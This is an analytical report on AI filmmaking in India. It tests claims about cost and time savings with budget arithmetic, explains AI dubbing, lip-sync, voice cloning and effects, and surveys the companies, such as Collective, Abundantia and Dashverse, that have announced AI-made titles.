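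Some mythological and devotional films are already cheap. At one-fifth of ₹200 crore, an AI-generated film would cost as much as the animated "Mahavatar Narsimha". "Hanuman Ansh", the devotional hit of summer 2026, cost only ₹1.75–2 crore, according to *Trivikram Backs Out, Hanuman Ansh Takes on His Film* (Kumar, 2026). An AI-generated film at one-fifth of ₹150 crore would cost at least 15 times as much. It is unclear whether the makers of "Hanuman Ansh" used AI, but as a biographical film it presumably needed few scenes with armies or flying gods.

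At the other extreme, the reported budget for the live-action "Ramayana" covers two films. If they cost the same, one-fifth of each film's cost would be about ₹400 crore.

### Which parts of a budget shrink

A producer can estimate the total saving by splitting a conventional budget into parts and asking how much of each would remain:

new cost ratio = sum of (share × remaining fraction) + new costs

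Each part's share is its fraction of the old budget. The remaining fraction is the fraction of that part's old cost that the producer still has to pay. New costs, such as computing and AI engineers, are also expressed as a fraction of the old budget.

The parts of a film's budget that AI can't cut limit the total savings. Suppose that writing, direction and music make up 15% of the budget and cost the same with or without AI. To bring the total down to 20% of the old budget, the other 85% has to shrink to 5%, which is about 6% of what those parts used to cost (5 ÷ 85). That 5% also has to cover any new costs. If computing and engineers add 3% of the old budget, only 2% is left for everything else, or just over 2% of its old cost (2 ÷ 85). If the parts that AI can't cut make up more than 20% of the budget, no improvement in video models can bring the total down to one-fifth.

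The following example uses invented numbers for a ₹100 crore live-action mythological without a major star. All the amounts are in crore.

| Part of the budget | Old cost | Fraction remaining | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, direction and music | ₹10 | 100% | ₹10 |
| Cast | ₹15 | 20% | ₹3 |
| Sets, costumes, crew and shoot | ₹35 | 10% | ₹3.5 |
| Visual effects | ₹30 | 10% | ₹3 |
| Editing and sound | ₹10 | 75% | ₹7.5 |
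| AI engineers and computing | – | – | ₹6 |
| Total | ₹100 | 33% | ₹33 |

Even 90% cuts to the shoot and the effects reduce the film's budget by only 67%. More than half of the new budget goes on writing, direction, music, editing and sound. To save 80% and bring the budget down to one-fifth of the original, the producer would have to spend much less on those as well, perhaps by hiring less experienced people, and that saving would have little to do with video generation.

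AI saves a larger percentage on a grander film. Suppose the director wants bigger palaces and armies, which add ₹100 crore to the cost of a conventional shoot and effects. They add only 10% of that, or ₹10 crore, to the AI version, bringing its total to ₹43 crore. Its computing bill hardly changes, because suppliers generally charge by a clip's length and resolution. The AI version now costs 21.5% as much as the conventional one, close to Regulapati's one-fifth. The saving has risen from 67% to almost 79%, although the studio is no more efficient. This is probably why Regulapati limited his claim to genres such as mythology and fantasy.

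Adding a star has the opposite effect if he charges the same fee for both versions. A fee of ₹40 crore for the original ₹100 crore film, and again for the use of his face in the AI version, raises the budgets to ₹140 crore and ₹73 crore and reduces the saving to 48%. If the producer leaves him out of the AI version, the saving is 76%, but more than a third of it comes from not paying his fee.

### The bill for clips and staff

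New costs are the hardest part of the formula to estimate because the price of a generated clip depends on the model, the resolution and any discount the studio has negotiated. If a supplier charges 40 US cents per second of video, generating every shot in a 20-minute episode (1,200 seconds) once would cost $480.

Discarded takes multiply that cost. At Genre.ai's rate of one usable clip in every 20 to 27, the same episode would need 24,000 to 32,000 seconds of video and cost $9,600–12,800. A hundred episodes would cost about $1–1.3 million (₹8.6–11.5 crore at ₹90 to the dollar), or 4–8% of Subramaniam's conventional price. If the studio could keep one clip in four, the series would cost about ₹1.7 crore, or around 1% of the conventional price.

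A studio can reduce the number of discarded clips by spending more time on each prompt. "Kaliyug Rising: The Revenge", the mythology-inspired crime film that a small team made in a week, cost close to ₹40,000, or about $440. Its director, Prataya Saha, told Datta that the prompts had to be perfect because the budget was so small. The team used its own time to avoid paying for failed clips. The ₹40,000 probably covers little beyond software, since it would hardly pay professional wages for people working day and night for a week.

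Collective also has to pay its 130 to 140 people. Assuming an average cost of ₹1 lakh per person per month, the annual payroll is about ₹16 crore. Adding the cost of the clips, if Collective wastes them at the same rate as Genre.ai, brings the total to ₹24–28 crore for a series that occupies the entire studio for a year.

That fits within the ₹30–40 crore implied by Regulapati's one-fifth figure and leaves some money for voices, music and motion capture, so his figure is feasible, at least for a 100-episode series this ambitious. If the work took the whole studio two years, payroll and clips alone would cost ₹40–45 crore, and his claim would be wrong. On these assumptions, Subramaniam's one-hundredth figure can't be the total cost, because ₹1.5–2 crore would pay the staff for only five or six weeks.

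Cheaper computing would help these studios less than their enthusiasm for new models might suggest. An Nvidia executive told a film festival in New Delhi that the company was working to cut computing costs so that anyone could make something substantial, The Business Standard reported. That could help someone like Saha a lot. But in the "Mahabharat" example, halving the price of clips would save ₹4–6 crore, or roughly 2–4% of a conventional budget of ₹150–200 crore. Finishing the series three months sooner would save about as much in wages.

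Studios also have to pay for tools and premises before production starts. Abundantia Entertainment, Collective's partner on the Hanuman film, has announced an investment in an $11 million (about ₹99 crore) AI studio. Spread over ten films, that adds roughly ₹10 crore to each. If Abundantia makes only three, it adds ₹33 crore to each, which could be more than the rest of the production costs. Neither Regulapati nor Subramaniam has said whether his figures include a share of what Collective paid for Galleri5 or spent on developing its software. A company that counts only the extra cost of the next title will report a much larger saving than one that also counts these upfront costs.

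### Other films and forecasts

The filmmaker Vivek Anchalia produced "Naisha" outside Collective in 2025, and exchange4media calls it India's first full-length AI-generated feature. According to Semafor's *Bollywood embraces AI tools for moviemaking* (2026), the film was 95% AI-generated, and its budget was 15% of a traditional Bollywood film's.

That saving looks even bigger than Regulapati's partly because "Naisha" lasts only 75 minutes, while Hindi films commonly run for 130 to 150. Per minute, which is a fairer comparison, it cost 26–30% of the usual amount, a saving of 70–74%. Anchalia also reworked the film with newer tools after completing it. If the 15% doesn't include that work, the saving is smaller still.

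Vikram Malhotra, Abundantia's founder, told exchange4media that AI could save "anywhere between 50–90% of the budget" compared with traditional effects or live action. That range is so wide that a film that would normally cost ₹400 crore might cost ₹200 crore or ₹40 crore. Banerjee suggested that a ₹100 crore fantasy could now cost ₹30 crore or less. Malhotra is a producer with AI films to sell, and Banerjee was describing what could happen, so neither figure confirms Regulapati's.

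Consultants and banks expect much less. Banerjee cites a projection by the bank Morgan Stanley that generative AI could cut media companies' production costs by about 10% overall and as much as 30% in television and film. The larger saving depends on companies fully integrating AI into scripting, previsualisation and post-production. She also cites a *Broadcast and Film* industry report that forecast savings of 20–30% by 2026, especially in post-production and set design. The accounting firm PwC put potential savings at ₹70–80 crore on large productions, which would be about 30% of the budget of a ₹250 crore mythological film.

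EY's 15% saving is for whole media companies, so it could be consistent with an 80% saving on a mythological. By the budget formula, if 19% of a company's spending went on work whose cost AI could cut by 80%, and AI had no effect on the rest, the company would save 0.19 × 0.80, or about 15%. The rest would include marketing, sports rights, office staff and ordinary dramas.

Studios can also cut costs without generative AI. Disney's StageCraft system surrounds actors with large LED screens that show computer-made scenery, so a crew can film a desert or a palace scene indoors. According to Banerjee, such virtual production has cut shooting costs by up to a third. Comparing an AI-generated title with a traditional location shoot therefore overstates what AI saves, because virtual production could already provide some of those savings. In the ₹100 crore example, a one-third cut would take almost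 ₹12 crore off the cost of the shoot. The AI version would then cost 37% of the reduced budget, instead of 33% of the original.

### A quarter of the time

Regulapati's other claim, that AI has cut production time to a quarter, is easier to test because release dates are public. In August 2025, Collective and Abundantia announced "Chiranjeevi Hanuman – The Eternal" for release on Hanuman's festival in early April 2026, less than eight months later. A mythological feature normally takes two to three years, according to exchange4media, and a quarter of that is six to nine months, so the original schedule matched Regulapati's claim.

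Malhotra was already more cautious by November 2025. He was aiming for mid-2026 and planned to complete the Hanuman film and "Jai Santoshi Mata", a half-live-action, half-AI film about a goddess, in 10 to 12 months each. That would be 28–50% of the normal schedule, so even the producer planned to take longer than Regulapati's figure of a quarter of the usual time.

The Hanuman film missed both dates. Variety India reported that it would still come out in 2026, but it doesn't appear to have reached cinemas by early December. By then, almost 16 months had passed since the announcement, which is 44–67% of a normal production schedule, or more if work began earlier.

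The music and edit were holding the film up, so the delay doesn't prove that Galleri5 was slow to generate the pictures. The producers may also have wanted to avoid competing with the live-action "Ramayana" or to benefit from the interest it created.

As with budgets, the stages that AI hardly speeds up limit the total time saved. A conventional film might take 30 months: six for writing and design, six for the shoot, twelve for effects, and six for editing, music and sound. If AI reduced the shoot and effects from 18 months to three, the film would still take 15 months, half the original time. Cutting the total to a quarter, or seven and a half months, would require the writing, design, editing, music and sound to become much faster or overlap with the AI generation. Some overlap is realistic, since an editor can start on the first scenes while operators are still generating later ones.

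The savings forecast for the industry are again smaller than those Collective promises. The *Broadcast and Film* report that Banerjee cites found that AI was shortening production schedules by up to 40%, which would cut a 90-day shoot to 54 days. According to NiftyTrader, Subramaniam said that AI has compressed timelines from weeks to days, but NiftyTrader's own table applies this only to previsualisation. Microsoft credits AI with "50 percent faster production timelines" at Dashverse, whose micro-drama "Raftaar" runs 90 minutes over 45 episodes. Microsoft's figure could mean that a production takes half as long, or that it moves at 1.5 times the old speed and so takes two-thirds as long.

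Amish Tripathi, an author working on a video game called "Age Of Bhaarat", gives an example much closer to Regulapati's figure. He told Banerjee that game developers could now do two years' work in five months, about 21% of the time it used to take. "Your biggest cost is time," he said. A studio that pays its staff every month saves wages when it finishes early. On the payroll assumed for Collective, each month saved is worth about ₹1.35 crore, although a studio with several productions can move people to the next one.

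Conventional television production in India is already fast. Star Plus, which also shows Collective's series, broadcast a live-action "Mahabharat" of 267 episodes in about eleven months in 2013 and 2014. The second season of the AI version, with 25 episodes, was due on 24 November 2026, thirteen months after the first season began. Galleri5 was presumably still working on the first season for part of that time, and on the Hanuman film, so these dates don't measure how long an episode takes to make. But they make it unlikely that AI delivers a television epic four times as fast as an ordinary Indian serial. Regulapati's figure of a quarter of the time makes more sense as a comparison with films or series that need years of effects work.

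Improvements in AI can also lengthen a production. "Naisha" was complete in May 2025, but Anchalia postponed its cinema release to enhance it with more sophisticated tools. He set a new target of December, a delay of about seven months. Filmmakers who shoot with cameras rarely have reason to replace good footage when a better camera comes out, but an impressive AI-generated shot can look crude within months, and regenerating it is cheap enough to be tempting. The editor, composer and sound team may then have to adjust their work.

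Short films avoid many of these problems. The "Kaliyug Rising" team spent seven hours writing prompts for each 30-second piece. At that pace, one person working 24 hours a day could prepare at most 24 pieces in a week, or 12 minutes of film, so theirs is probably a short unless several people wrote prompts at once. A 130-minute feature would need 260 pieces and 1,820 hours of prompt writing, which would take one person about 228 eight-hour days, or ten people about 23.

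A conventional crew can't speed up a shoot in the same way, because its lead actor can't be on ten sets at once. But ten prompt writers would have to keep faces, light and movement consistent across each other's scenes. Saha and his collaborator Ankush Deva had to constantly adjust the light and movement in their first "Kaliyug Rising" film, even though only the two of them were directing.

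## AI dubbing and effects in films shot with actors

Indian studios use AI on films shot with actors mainly to release them in more languages and to add scenery, crowds and effects that would be expensive to film. AI can save less on these films than on fully AI-generated ones because the studio still has to pay for the shoot, but the studio doesn't have to keep a character's face from changing between shots.

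### How a Hindi film reaches Telugu viewers

India has 22 official languages and hundreds of dialects, which split the country into what The Business Standard calls "micro-markets". The film industry works in more than ten major languages, many with their own stars and loyal audiences, according to The Hollywood Reporter India. To make a Hindi film a national hit, a producer has to dub it, usually into at least Telugu and Tamil.

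To dub a Hindi film into Telugu without AI, a translator first rewrites the dialogue, trying to keep the meaning and make each line take about as long to say as the original. A dubbing coordinator finds the voice artists, who watch each scene in a studio and speak their lines over it while a dubbing director corrects them. An engineer then cleans up the recordings and mixes them with the original music and effects.

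When a Hindi film is dubbed into Telugu, the actors' lips still form Hindi words. The Hindi word for water, "paani", starts with closed lips, but a Telugu viewer hears "neellu", which starts with open lips. A good translator can avoid some of these mismatches by choosing a different word, though this often loses some of the meaning. A studio can avoid them altogether by shooting every dialogue scene twice, once in each language, but that lengthens the shoot and requires actors who are convincing in both.

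### Changing an actor's mouth

Visual dubbing alters the actor's mouth and jaw on screen to match the new language. It starts with the same translation and voice recording as an ordinary dub. In a typical system, software then marks when each speech sound in the recording begins and ends. The timing has to be precise because a speaker's lips stay closed for a "p" for only two or three frames, each lasting about 42 milliseconds at 24 frames a second.

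Next, the software tracks the actor's head, masks the lower part of the face and generates a new one with the right mouth shape for each sound. It uses other frames of the same actor as a reference for his teeth, skin and stubble. The jaw has to change too, because an open "aa" lowers it, stretches the cheeks and moves the shadow on the neck.

The new mouth must then match the light, grain and motion blur of the original face. Beards, turned heads and hands that pass in front of the lips make this difficult. Finally, staff check the result and send bad shots back. A mouth in a close-up can be several metres wide on an IMAX screen, and a long film has many frames to check. "War 2", a Hindi action film of 2 hours 50 minutes, has about 245,000, although many of them show nobody talking.

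Reuters watched a demonstration of VisualDub, a visual dubbing tool made by the Bengaluru startup NeuralGarage. Co-founder Subhabrata Debnath took a clip of a character speaking English and added a German soundtrack. Within minutes, the character's lips and jaw moved in sync with the German. This shows that the tool is fast, but it was a fairly easy test because the character was AI-generated, so viewers had no real person's way of speaking to compare it with.

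The makers of the live-action "Ramayana" used a more laborious method for the English version, which the producer Namit Malhotra described in Bollywood Hungama's *Ramayana English trailer* (2026). Voice actors first recorded the English dialogue, though the three leads, Ranbir Kapoor, Yash and Sai Pallavi, voiced their own parts. Then a "human driver", someone whose face and lips suited the actor on screen, mouthed the words to match the recording. The filmmakers used AI only at the end, to merge those movements with the actor's face. Other systems use software to work out the mouth shapes from the sound.

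The tool came from the effects company DNEG, one of the film's producers. DNEG had been building up this technology, and its AI company Brahma bought the AI developer Metaphysic in February 2025 (DNEG, *Brahma Announces the Acquisition of Metaphysic*, 2025). "Ramayana" therefore also advertises software that its producers want to sell, which gives Malhotra a motive to praise the results.

### Copying an actor's voice

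Voice cloning changes a film's sound but not its picture. A model learns the recognisable features of a person's voice from recordings, such as pitch, tone and rhythm, and can then generate new speech that sounds like that person. Some systems work from text, so the software also has to supply the emotion. Others work from a performance. For example, a Telugu voice artist acts the scene, and the software makes the recording sound like the Hindi star while keeping the artist's timing and feeling.

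The director M.G. Srinivas used voice cloning on "Ghost" to dub the Kannada dialogue of its star, Shiva Rajkumar, into three other languages in the actor's own voice. Srinivas told The Hollywood Reporter India that audiences couldn't distinguish the results from the original, but he cited no listening test to support this. He later co-founded a dubbing company, AI Samhitha.

For the Telugu version of "War 2", Yash Raj Films apparently used AI to make dubbing artists sound like Hrithik Roshan, according to a trade report that LatestLY quoted before the release. His co-star Jr NTR, a Telugu star, dubbed his own lines.

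Voice cloning saves little money on a big film, because voice artists are paid little. Ghazal Khanna, who has dubbed Netflix titles, told The Hollywood Reporter India that voice artists earn around ₹3,000 a day on average. At that rate, 20 artists working for ten days would cost ₹6 lakh, or 0.06% of a ₹100 crore budget. Even if studio hire and higher pay for the lead voices raised the cost tenfold, dubbing would take up only 0.6% of the budget. A streaming service with a huge library has much more to gain. JioHotstar plans to use a voice-cloning and lip-sync system called "Voice Print" on its films, series and sports commentary, while voice artists fear for their livelihoods.

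Visual dubbing, which alters actors' lip movements to match the dubbed speech, usually adds to a film's costs because the studio still has to pay for a translation and a voice track. It saves money only if the studio would otherwise have shot the scenes twice. Most producers use it to earn more from each language version.

### What a new language earns

Yash Raj used VisualDub on the whole of "War 2" for its Telugu release in August 2025. The cast had performed the film entirely in Hindi, so even Jr NTR, whose own language is Telugu, needed his lip movements altered to match the Telugu dialogue, according to exchange4media's *NeuralGarage’s VisualDub enables lip-sync for multi-language theatrical films* (2026), which is based on a press release.

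*Indian startup claims to solve Bollywood’s dubbing dilemma with AI lip-syncing* reported before the release that the Telugu version had been certified as a "straight" film, meaning an original Telugu production. NeuralGarage's chief executive, Mandar Natekar, suggested that selling each language version as an original could double or treble what distributors pay in advance. The article expressed scepticism and said the test would be whether Telugu audiences accepted the film.

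There is still no good public evidence on that question. NeuralGarage's announcement a year later called the film a global milestone and listed many new clients, but it gave no price, quality score or ticket sales. Yash Raj didn't answer Reuters' questions. Apple TV's page for *War 2* (2025) lists both Hindi and Telugu as original audio, so the film is at least still billed as bilingual there. The page also shows a critics' score of 30% from 23 reviews, but that score is for the whole film and doesn't measure the quality of the dubbing.

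Telugu ticket sales alone wouldn't show whether the visual dub helped either, because Jr NTR would have drawn Telugu audiences even with badly matched lips. Republic World's *Before Ramayana, War 2 To Use AI Dub For Telugu Version* also listed Tamil, Kannada and Malayalam versions, but his greater fame in Telugu would skew a comparison with those too. A fairer test would show the ordinary dub and the visual dub in similar cinemas in the same city and compare sales after the first weekend, once viewers had told their friends.

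Creativeland Studios released "Krishnavataram" in May 2026, and VisualDub produced Tamil, Telugu and English versions from the Hindi. The film could provide better evidence, but the announcement gave no sales figures for these versions either.

Far more figures are publicly available for "Ramayana." The first of its two parts had grossed over $100 million by mid-November, including $67 million in India, according to *India's film industry hopes a $420 million mythological epic can be a global hit* (Ganglani, 2026). Two weeks later, Outlook India's *Ramayana Box Office Day 24* (2026) reported that it was the second-highest-grossing Indian film ever.

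About a third of the mid-November total came from abroad, where the English version was supposed to help most. If the improved lip-sync raised those foreign takings by a tenth, the gain would be roughly $3 million before cinemas took their share, or about 1.5% of one part's cost, assuming the two parts split the $420 million budget equally. The true figure could be lower, since many foreign ticket buyers are of Indian origin and may have chosen the Hindi version. The Telugu news site Suryaa News reported in November 2026 that Western viewers also favoured the uncut Hindi film over the shorter English dub, apparently in part because they wanted the songs.

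### Mountains, crowds and palaces

The filmmaker Arfi Lamba needed to show a family stranded in a cable car high in the Canadian mountains, but he couldn't afford to film there. He had mountains filmed in the Italian Alps, which was cheaper, and used AI to make them look Canadian, partly by adding ice. Nothing else in the film was shot abroad. "If we had no AI, the footage would not have worked," he said in Arab News' *How AI is transforming India's largest film industry* (2026).

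Lamba gave no costs, and AI wasn't responsible for everything he saved. Filmmakers could already keep a cast at home by filming the actors in front of a screen and having an effects artist add the view. Filming the Alps instead of Canada saved more, and AI made that possible by changing the ice and snow. An effects studio could have done the same work by hand for a higher fee.

To put an actor in front of a mountain he never visited, effects artists have to cut him out of the original shot, work out how the camera moved and add a background that moves the same way. Cutting out an actor, or rotoscoping, can mean tracing his outline in every frame, and a five-second shot has 120 frames. The colourist Sidharth Meer told The Hollywood Reporter India that tasks like these used to take hours and take a fraction of that with AI tools. On the action film "Jigra", his team used face tracking to isolate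 and enhance Alia Bhatt's eyes without tracing them frame by frame.

The producers of "Gandhi" (1982) hired hundreds of thousands of extras, according to a comparison with the effects-heavy "RRR" by the Center for the Advanced Study of India. But long before generative AI, effects artists could copy a few hundred extras into an army. A producer who uses AI for a crowd today saves only the difference in cost between AI and older digital effects, which is much less than the wages of 100,000 people.

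AI can also extend a period set. The crew builds the doorway and the part of the street that the actors touch, and software generates the rest of the city. Rahi Anil Barve, who directed the horror film "Tumbbad", went much further with "Mann-Pishach". He filmed two actors on an iPhone and used AI to generate their costumes and everything around them. The 80-minute film cost under ₹33,000, which would pay one voice artist for eleven days, so the figure almost certainly doesn't include normal wages. Barve left out spoken dialogue because AI still handled it badly.

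Actors may find AI-generated scenery harder to work with than a real set. In ThePrint's *Pouty heroines, perfect palaces*, Rohit Bose Roy described performing in "IRaH" on empty sets, reacting to a helicopter and an enemy that weren't there. Green screens cause the same difficulty, but actors will face it more often if studios generate more of their scenery.

### Smaller savings and less resistance

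Kiran Prasad, who runs the Mumbai studio of the effects company ILM, said in VFX Voice's *The Indian VFX Industry* (2026) that effects account for as much as 30–40% of some Indian film budgets, up from about 5% four or five years earlier. In the same article, Hitesh Shah, who runs the effects company BOT VFX, said that Indian films still don't use many effects and have tight budgets for them. Both can be right if a few epics spend heavily on effects and most films don't.

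In the earlier invented example of a ₹100 crore mythological film, effects cost ₹30 crore. If AI halved that and saved another ₹5 crore on sets, travel and extras, while software and specialists added ₹2 crore, the producer would save ₹18 crore, or 18%, compared with 67% for generating the whole film. For a drama that spends 5% of its budget on effects, halving that cost would save only 2.5% of the budget. Indian studios' low wages further limit the savings from automating rotoscoping, camera tracking and the painting out of unwanted objects, the tasks that Digital Domain's Sudhir Reddy expects AI to affect most.

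These smaller savings should be easier to verify, because a producer can ask an effects studio and an AI company to quote for the same 50 shots. Many AI-generated titles would never have been made in live action, so they have no live-action cost to compare. But Indian producers don't seem to publish such quotes, so for now the smaller savings are more plausible than Regulapati's 80% but no better documented.

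Audiences seem to object less when AI assists actors than when it replaces them. For the 2025 Malayalam film "Rekhachithram", the makers fed more than a thousand old photographs of the star Mammootty, who is in his seventies, into an AI system to create a younger version of him. They also altered a dead screenwriter's lip movements in archive footage so that he appeared to say new lines. The film grossed over ₹57 crore, and The Hollywood Reporter India found no discernible backlash. A YouGov poll cited by Duke University found people far less willing to accept AI that generates characters and footage or replaces actors, though Indian viewers may feel differently.

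Films shot with real actors can still draw complaints, as Eros learned when it gave "Raanjhanaa" a new ending. Palat, in *Ranbir Kapoor’s Ramayana English trailer*, reported a backlash from fans who thought the voices in the "Ramayana" trailer sounded synthetic. Eastern Eye's *'Ramayana' AI lip-sync technology hailed as 'future of global cinema'* found mostly praise for the lip movements, but some viewers thought the delivery slightly artificial. If Malhotra's account is accurate, humans performed the voices that these viewers blamed on AI.

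The director, Nitesh Tiwari, responded at the Los Angeles premiere that the film used AI only for lip-sync and that real artists had dubbed all the voices (Hindustan Times, *Nitesh Tiwari clarifies AI is only used for lip-sync in Ramayana*, 2026). S.S. Rajamouli will reportedly have people dub his next epic, "Varanasi", into as many as 50 languages, which Kumar (2026) presented in *Rajamouli Mark* as proof of his perfectionism. Filmmakers in India can now defend AI lip-sync fairly easily, but the makers of the country's most expensive films still want audiences to know that the voices are human.

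## Which Indian companies make AI films

In 2026, Indian companies announced about two dozen films and series that they said would be made wholly or largely with AI. Only a few such titles have reached viewers. The best known is still "Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh".

### Collective's two slates

Collective announced eight Historyverse titles in January 2026. Three were films for cinemas, two were web series and the rest were "at various stages of development", according to MediaNews4U's *Collective Artists Network's HistoryVerse unveils India's largest history-inspired content slate* (2026). Subramaniam said he also wanted to build games and consumer brands around the stories. Any studio can make a Hanuman film, but Collective can own its design of Hanuman and reuse the digital character in a game at little extra cost.

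The second slate came in July, when the streaming service Zee5 agreed to carry six Historyverse titles (Bollywood Hungama's *Collective Studios partners with Zee 5 to unveil six AI-driven Historyverse originals* (2026)). They include a story about Garuda, the eagle who carries the god Vishnu, another about the deity of the Tirupati temple, and an adaptation of "Chandrakanta", an out-of-copyright Hindi fantasy novel from 1888. Zee5 plans to release all six in seven Indian languages.

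Eastern Eye's *The biggest AI bet in Indian streaming is built on Hindu mythology* gives no budget or release dates for the six, so it is hard to tell how large the investment is. None appears to have premiered by early December.

The two slates total 14 titles, but the real number may be lower. Two of the Zee5 titles are about Shiva, who was also on the January list. In June, Collective announced a separate show about King Vikramaditya and a talkative ghost, according to Indian Broadcasting World's *Historyverse unveils AI-powered 'Vikram Betal' series* (2026). The later "Vikram Betal Aur Nar Pishachani", one of the six Zee5 titles, is probably the same project.

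It is also unclear how much of each Zee5 title AI will generate. Bollywood Hungama's headline calls the titles "AI-driven", while Eastern Eye calls them "AI-assisted" and reports that the companies will use AI to support filmmakers, not replace them. Some of the titles could be live-action shows with AI scenery.

Collective depends on broadcasters and streaming services to show its series. JioStar has already ordered a second season of "Mahabharat", and its executive Alok Jain told Reuters that the company was exploring original stories in AI format, though he named no titles. Original stories would be a harder test because viewers wouldn't already know the characters.

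### Abundantia's ₹100 crore

Abundantia has made the only large financial commitment to AI filmmaking that is publicly known. In February 2026 its AI division, aiON, announced a ₹100 crore ($11 million) production studio with invideo, a company that sells AI video tools. Aaglave called it the largest structured commitment to AI filmmaking in India so far in *'AI Will Redefine Storytelling'*.

Some summaries of the Reuters report wrongly credit this ₹100 crore studio to Collective. The two companies are making the Hanuman film together, as The Hollywood Reporter India's *Chiranjeevi Hanuman* explained, but the studio is a separate venture.

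The partners plan five films over three years. Aaglave's term "production corpus" suggests that much of the money will pay for the films themselves, not only for software and premises. Divided equally, the corpus provides ₹20 crore per film, half the reported budget of the animated "Mahavatar Narsimha". If that covers a whole film, the film would cost one-fifth as much as a ₹100 crore mythological, which is the saving Regulapati claims. But the partners may intend to raise more money for each film.

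Vikram Malhotra, Abundantia's founder, told Reuters that he expects AI to account for a third of the company's revenue within three years. His forecast covers content "generated or assisted by AI", according to The Business Standard. A live-action thriller with AI-generated crowds could count, and nearly everything the company makes will count if AI tools become routine. AI's share would also rise if Abundantia's other films earned less. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to how many AI-generated films Malhotra expects to sell.

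### Regional, devotional and short-drama companies

STAGE, a regional-language streaming service, has made a film about Sir Chhotu Ram, a colonial-era farmers' leader and social reformer. STAGE says it used AI for the characters, voices, background score and 3D scenes. According to Rediff's *STAGE Pioneers AI Filmmaking With Sir Chhotu Ram Biopic* (2026), the company argues that AI can help cultures that filmmakers have neglected because conventional production is expensive.

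A period film needs old villages, costumes and crowds whether its audience is large or small, so a service with few subscribers may be unable to afford one without AI. That is a better argument for AI than most producers have. In September, Rediff reported that STAGE was about to release the film, but there is no clear confirmation that it did.

Hari Om, a devotional streaming app, spent 14 months building an in-house AI team and promised at least three cinema films within a financial year. Its long-term goal is six series a year. The first film, about the teacher who trains the princes of the Mahabharata in warfare, was due in June 2026, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *'Dronacharya'*. It isn't clear whether that film came out either. Hari Om also wants to make AI documentaries that promote tourism in individual states, which could give it income that doesn't depend on ticket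 sales.

Other companies make micro-dramas, serials for phones with episodes of a minute or two. The format suits AI because clips can be short, a small screen hides flaws, and a producer can drop an unpopular story before spending much on it. Dashverse has already released "Raftaar". Microsoft's *Dashverse* credits AI with cutting costs by 75% and says Dashverse's app, DashReels, earns more than $2 million a month. That revenue is for the whole app, so it doesn't show what AI dramas earn.

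EloElo, a live-entertainment company, launched its Dolphin AI Film Studio in November 2026. The studio makes micro-dramas and plans to expand into feature films, according to Business Today's *Beyond Bollywood* (2026). The move may be difficult because cinema audiences expect one story to hold their attention for two hours.

Smaller producers are also trying to reach cinemas. The advertising director Prabhakaran wrote, directed and edited "Avira", a Tamil AI film that draws on mythology. The cinema chain PVR plans to release it across India on 25 December. Daily Thanthi's *The first AI film to be released theatrically in India* (2026) describes it as the country's first full-length AI film, but exchange4media had already described "Naisha" that way.

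A film inspired by Maharaja Ranjit Singh, apparently "Maharaja in Denims", is due in April 2027. Its makers had to rebuild it three times, according to *AI Film inspired by Sikh Ruler set for April 2027 Release* (Manga, 2026).

The table separates released titles from those that companies have only announced. A dash means no figure appears to be public.

| Company | Title or programme | Money committed | Status in December 2026 |
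|---|---|---|---|
| Collective and JioStar | "Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh" | – | Released; second season due 24 November |
| Collective and Prasar Bharati | "Mahabharat" | – | Released; possibly a version of the series above |
| Dashverse | "Raftaar" | – | Released |
| Vivek Anchalia | "Naisha" | – | First completed in 2025; cinema release unconfirmed |
| STAGE | Sir Chhotu Ram film | – | Expected in September; release unconfirmed |
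| Hari Om | "Dronacharya" and other titles | – | First film due in June; release unconfirmed |
| Collective and Abundantia | "Chiranjeevi Hanuman – The Eternal" | – | Delayed |
| Collective | Eight Historyverse titles, probably including the Hanuman film | – | Announced in January |
| Collective and Zee5 | Six Historyverse titles | – | Announced in July; no sign of a premiere |
| Abundantia and invideo | Five films over three years | ₹100 crore | Announced in February |
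| EloElo | Dolphin AI Film Studio | – | Launched in November with micro-dramas |
| Light House Film Company | "Avira" | – | Due in cinemas on 25 December |
| Twenty21 and Intelliflicks | "Maharaja in Denims" | – | Apparently due in April 2027 |

The table leaves out films by individuals and very small teams, such as "Kaliyug Rising: The Revenge". There may be many of these, but they involve little money and few jobs.

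### AI's share of Indian output

India released more than 1,900 films in 2025, according to EY's *Stories, scale and impact* (2026). Even five AI-generated features would make up about 0.3% of that total.

The share would be below 1% even if every feature in the table came out in the same year. Collective has announced three cinema films, Abundantia five and Hari Om at least three. "Naisha", "Avira", "Maharaja in Denims" and the Chhotu Ram film bring the total to 15, or about 0.8% of 1,900. That total probably counts the Hanuman film twice.

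AI's share is even smaller by running time. India produced nearly 200,000 hours of content in 2025, 96% of it for television, according to EY's report. If each episode of "Mahabharat" lasts 20 minutes, 100 episodes come to about 33 hours, or 0.02% of a year's output. Indian producers would have to make 60 AI-generated series of that length every year to reach 1%.

Some executives expect much faster growth. Neeraj Roy of Hungama Digital Media predicts in EY's report that by 2030 the camera will no longer be the main tool of storytelling. For feature films alone, that would mean more than 950 AI-generated titles a year within four years, unless the number of conventional films falls sharply.

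The share of AI-assisted titles must be much higher, since dubbing, colour correction and effects software increasingly include AI. There seems to be no reliable count, and any count would depend on how much AI use qualifies, which could range from cleaning one sound recording to generating a whole city.

### What Google, Microsoft and Nvidia gain

The technology companies can't be doing this mainly for what Indian studios pay them today. Even if two dozen projects each bought $1–1.3 million of clips, the higher estimate for "Mahabharat", the total would be $24–31 million, roughly what Microsoft earns in an hour.

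Google gains publicity and future customers by working with Indian filmmakers. In August 2025, it began a five-part series with the Bollywood director Shakun Batra, using its video model Veo 3 and its filmmaking tool Flow. A respected director's work advertises the tools better than a technical demonstration, and Google can learn from Batra where they fall short. Mira Lane, a Google vice president, told Reuters that AI could let independent artists create complex sequences they otherwise couldn't afford. Those artists are also a large group of possible subscribers.

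In October 2026, Google Flow and Women in Film India launched a filmmaking contest, according to Bollywood Hungama's *Guneet Monga Kapoor-led Women in Film India and Google Flow join hands* (2026). The contest gives filmmakers a reason to learn Google's software. People who have spent weeks learning one company's tools are less likely to switch to another's, although frequent releases of new video models may still lead them to switch.

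Microsoft supplies the computing power for Galleri5's studio and its marketing business, which tracks trends and social media for brands. The marketing work may bring in steadier income, since brands need new advertisements every week. Microsoft also uses Collective in its own promotion, calling the Hanuman film "the world's first AI-generated feature film". The film hasn't come out, and Reuters dates the first full-length AI-animated feature to 2024.

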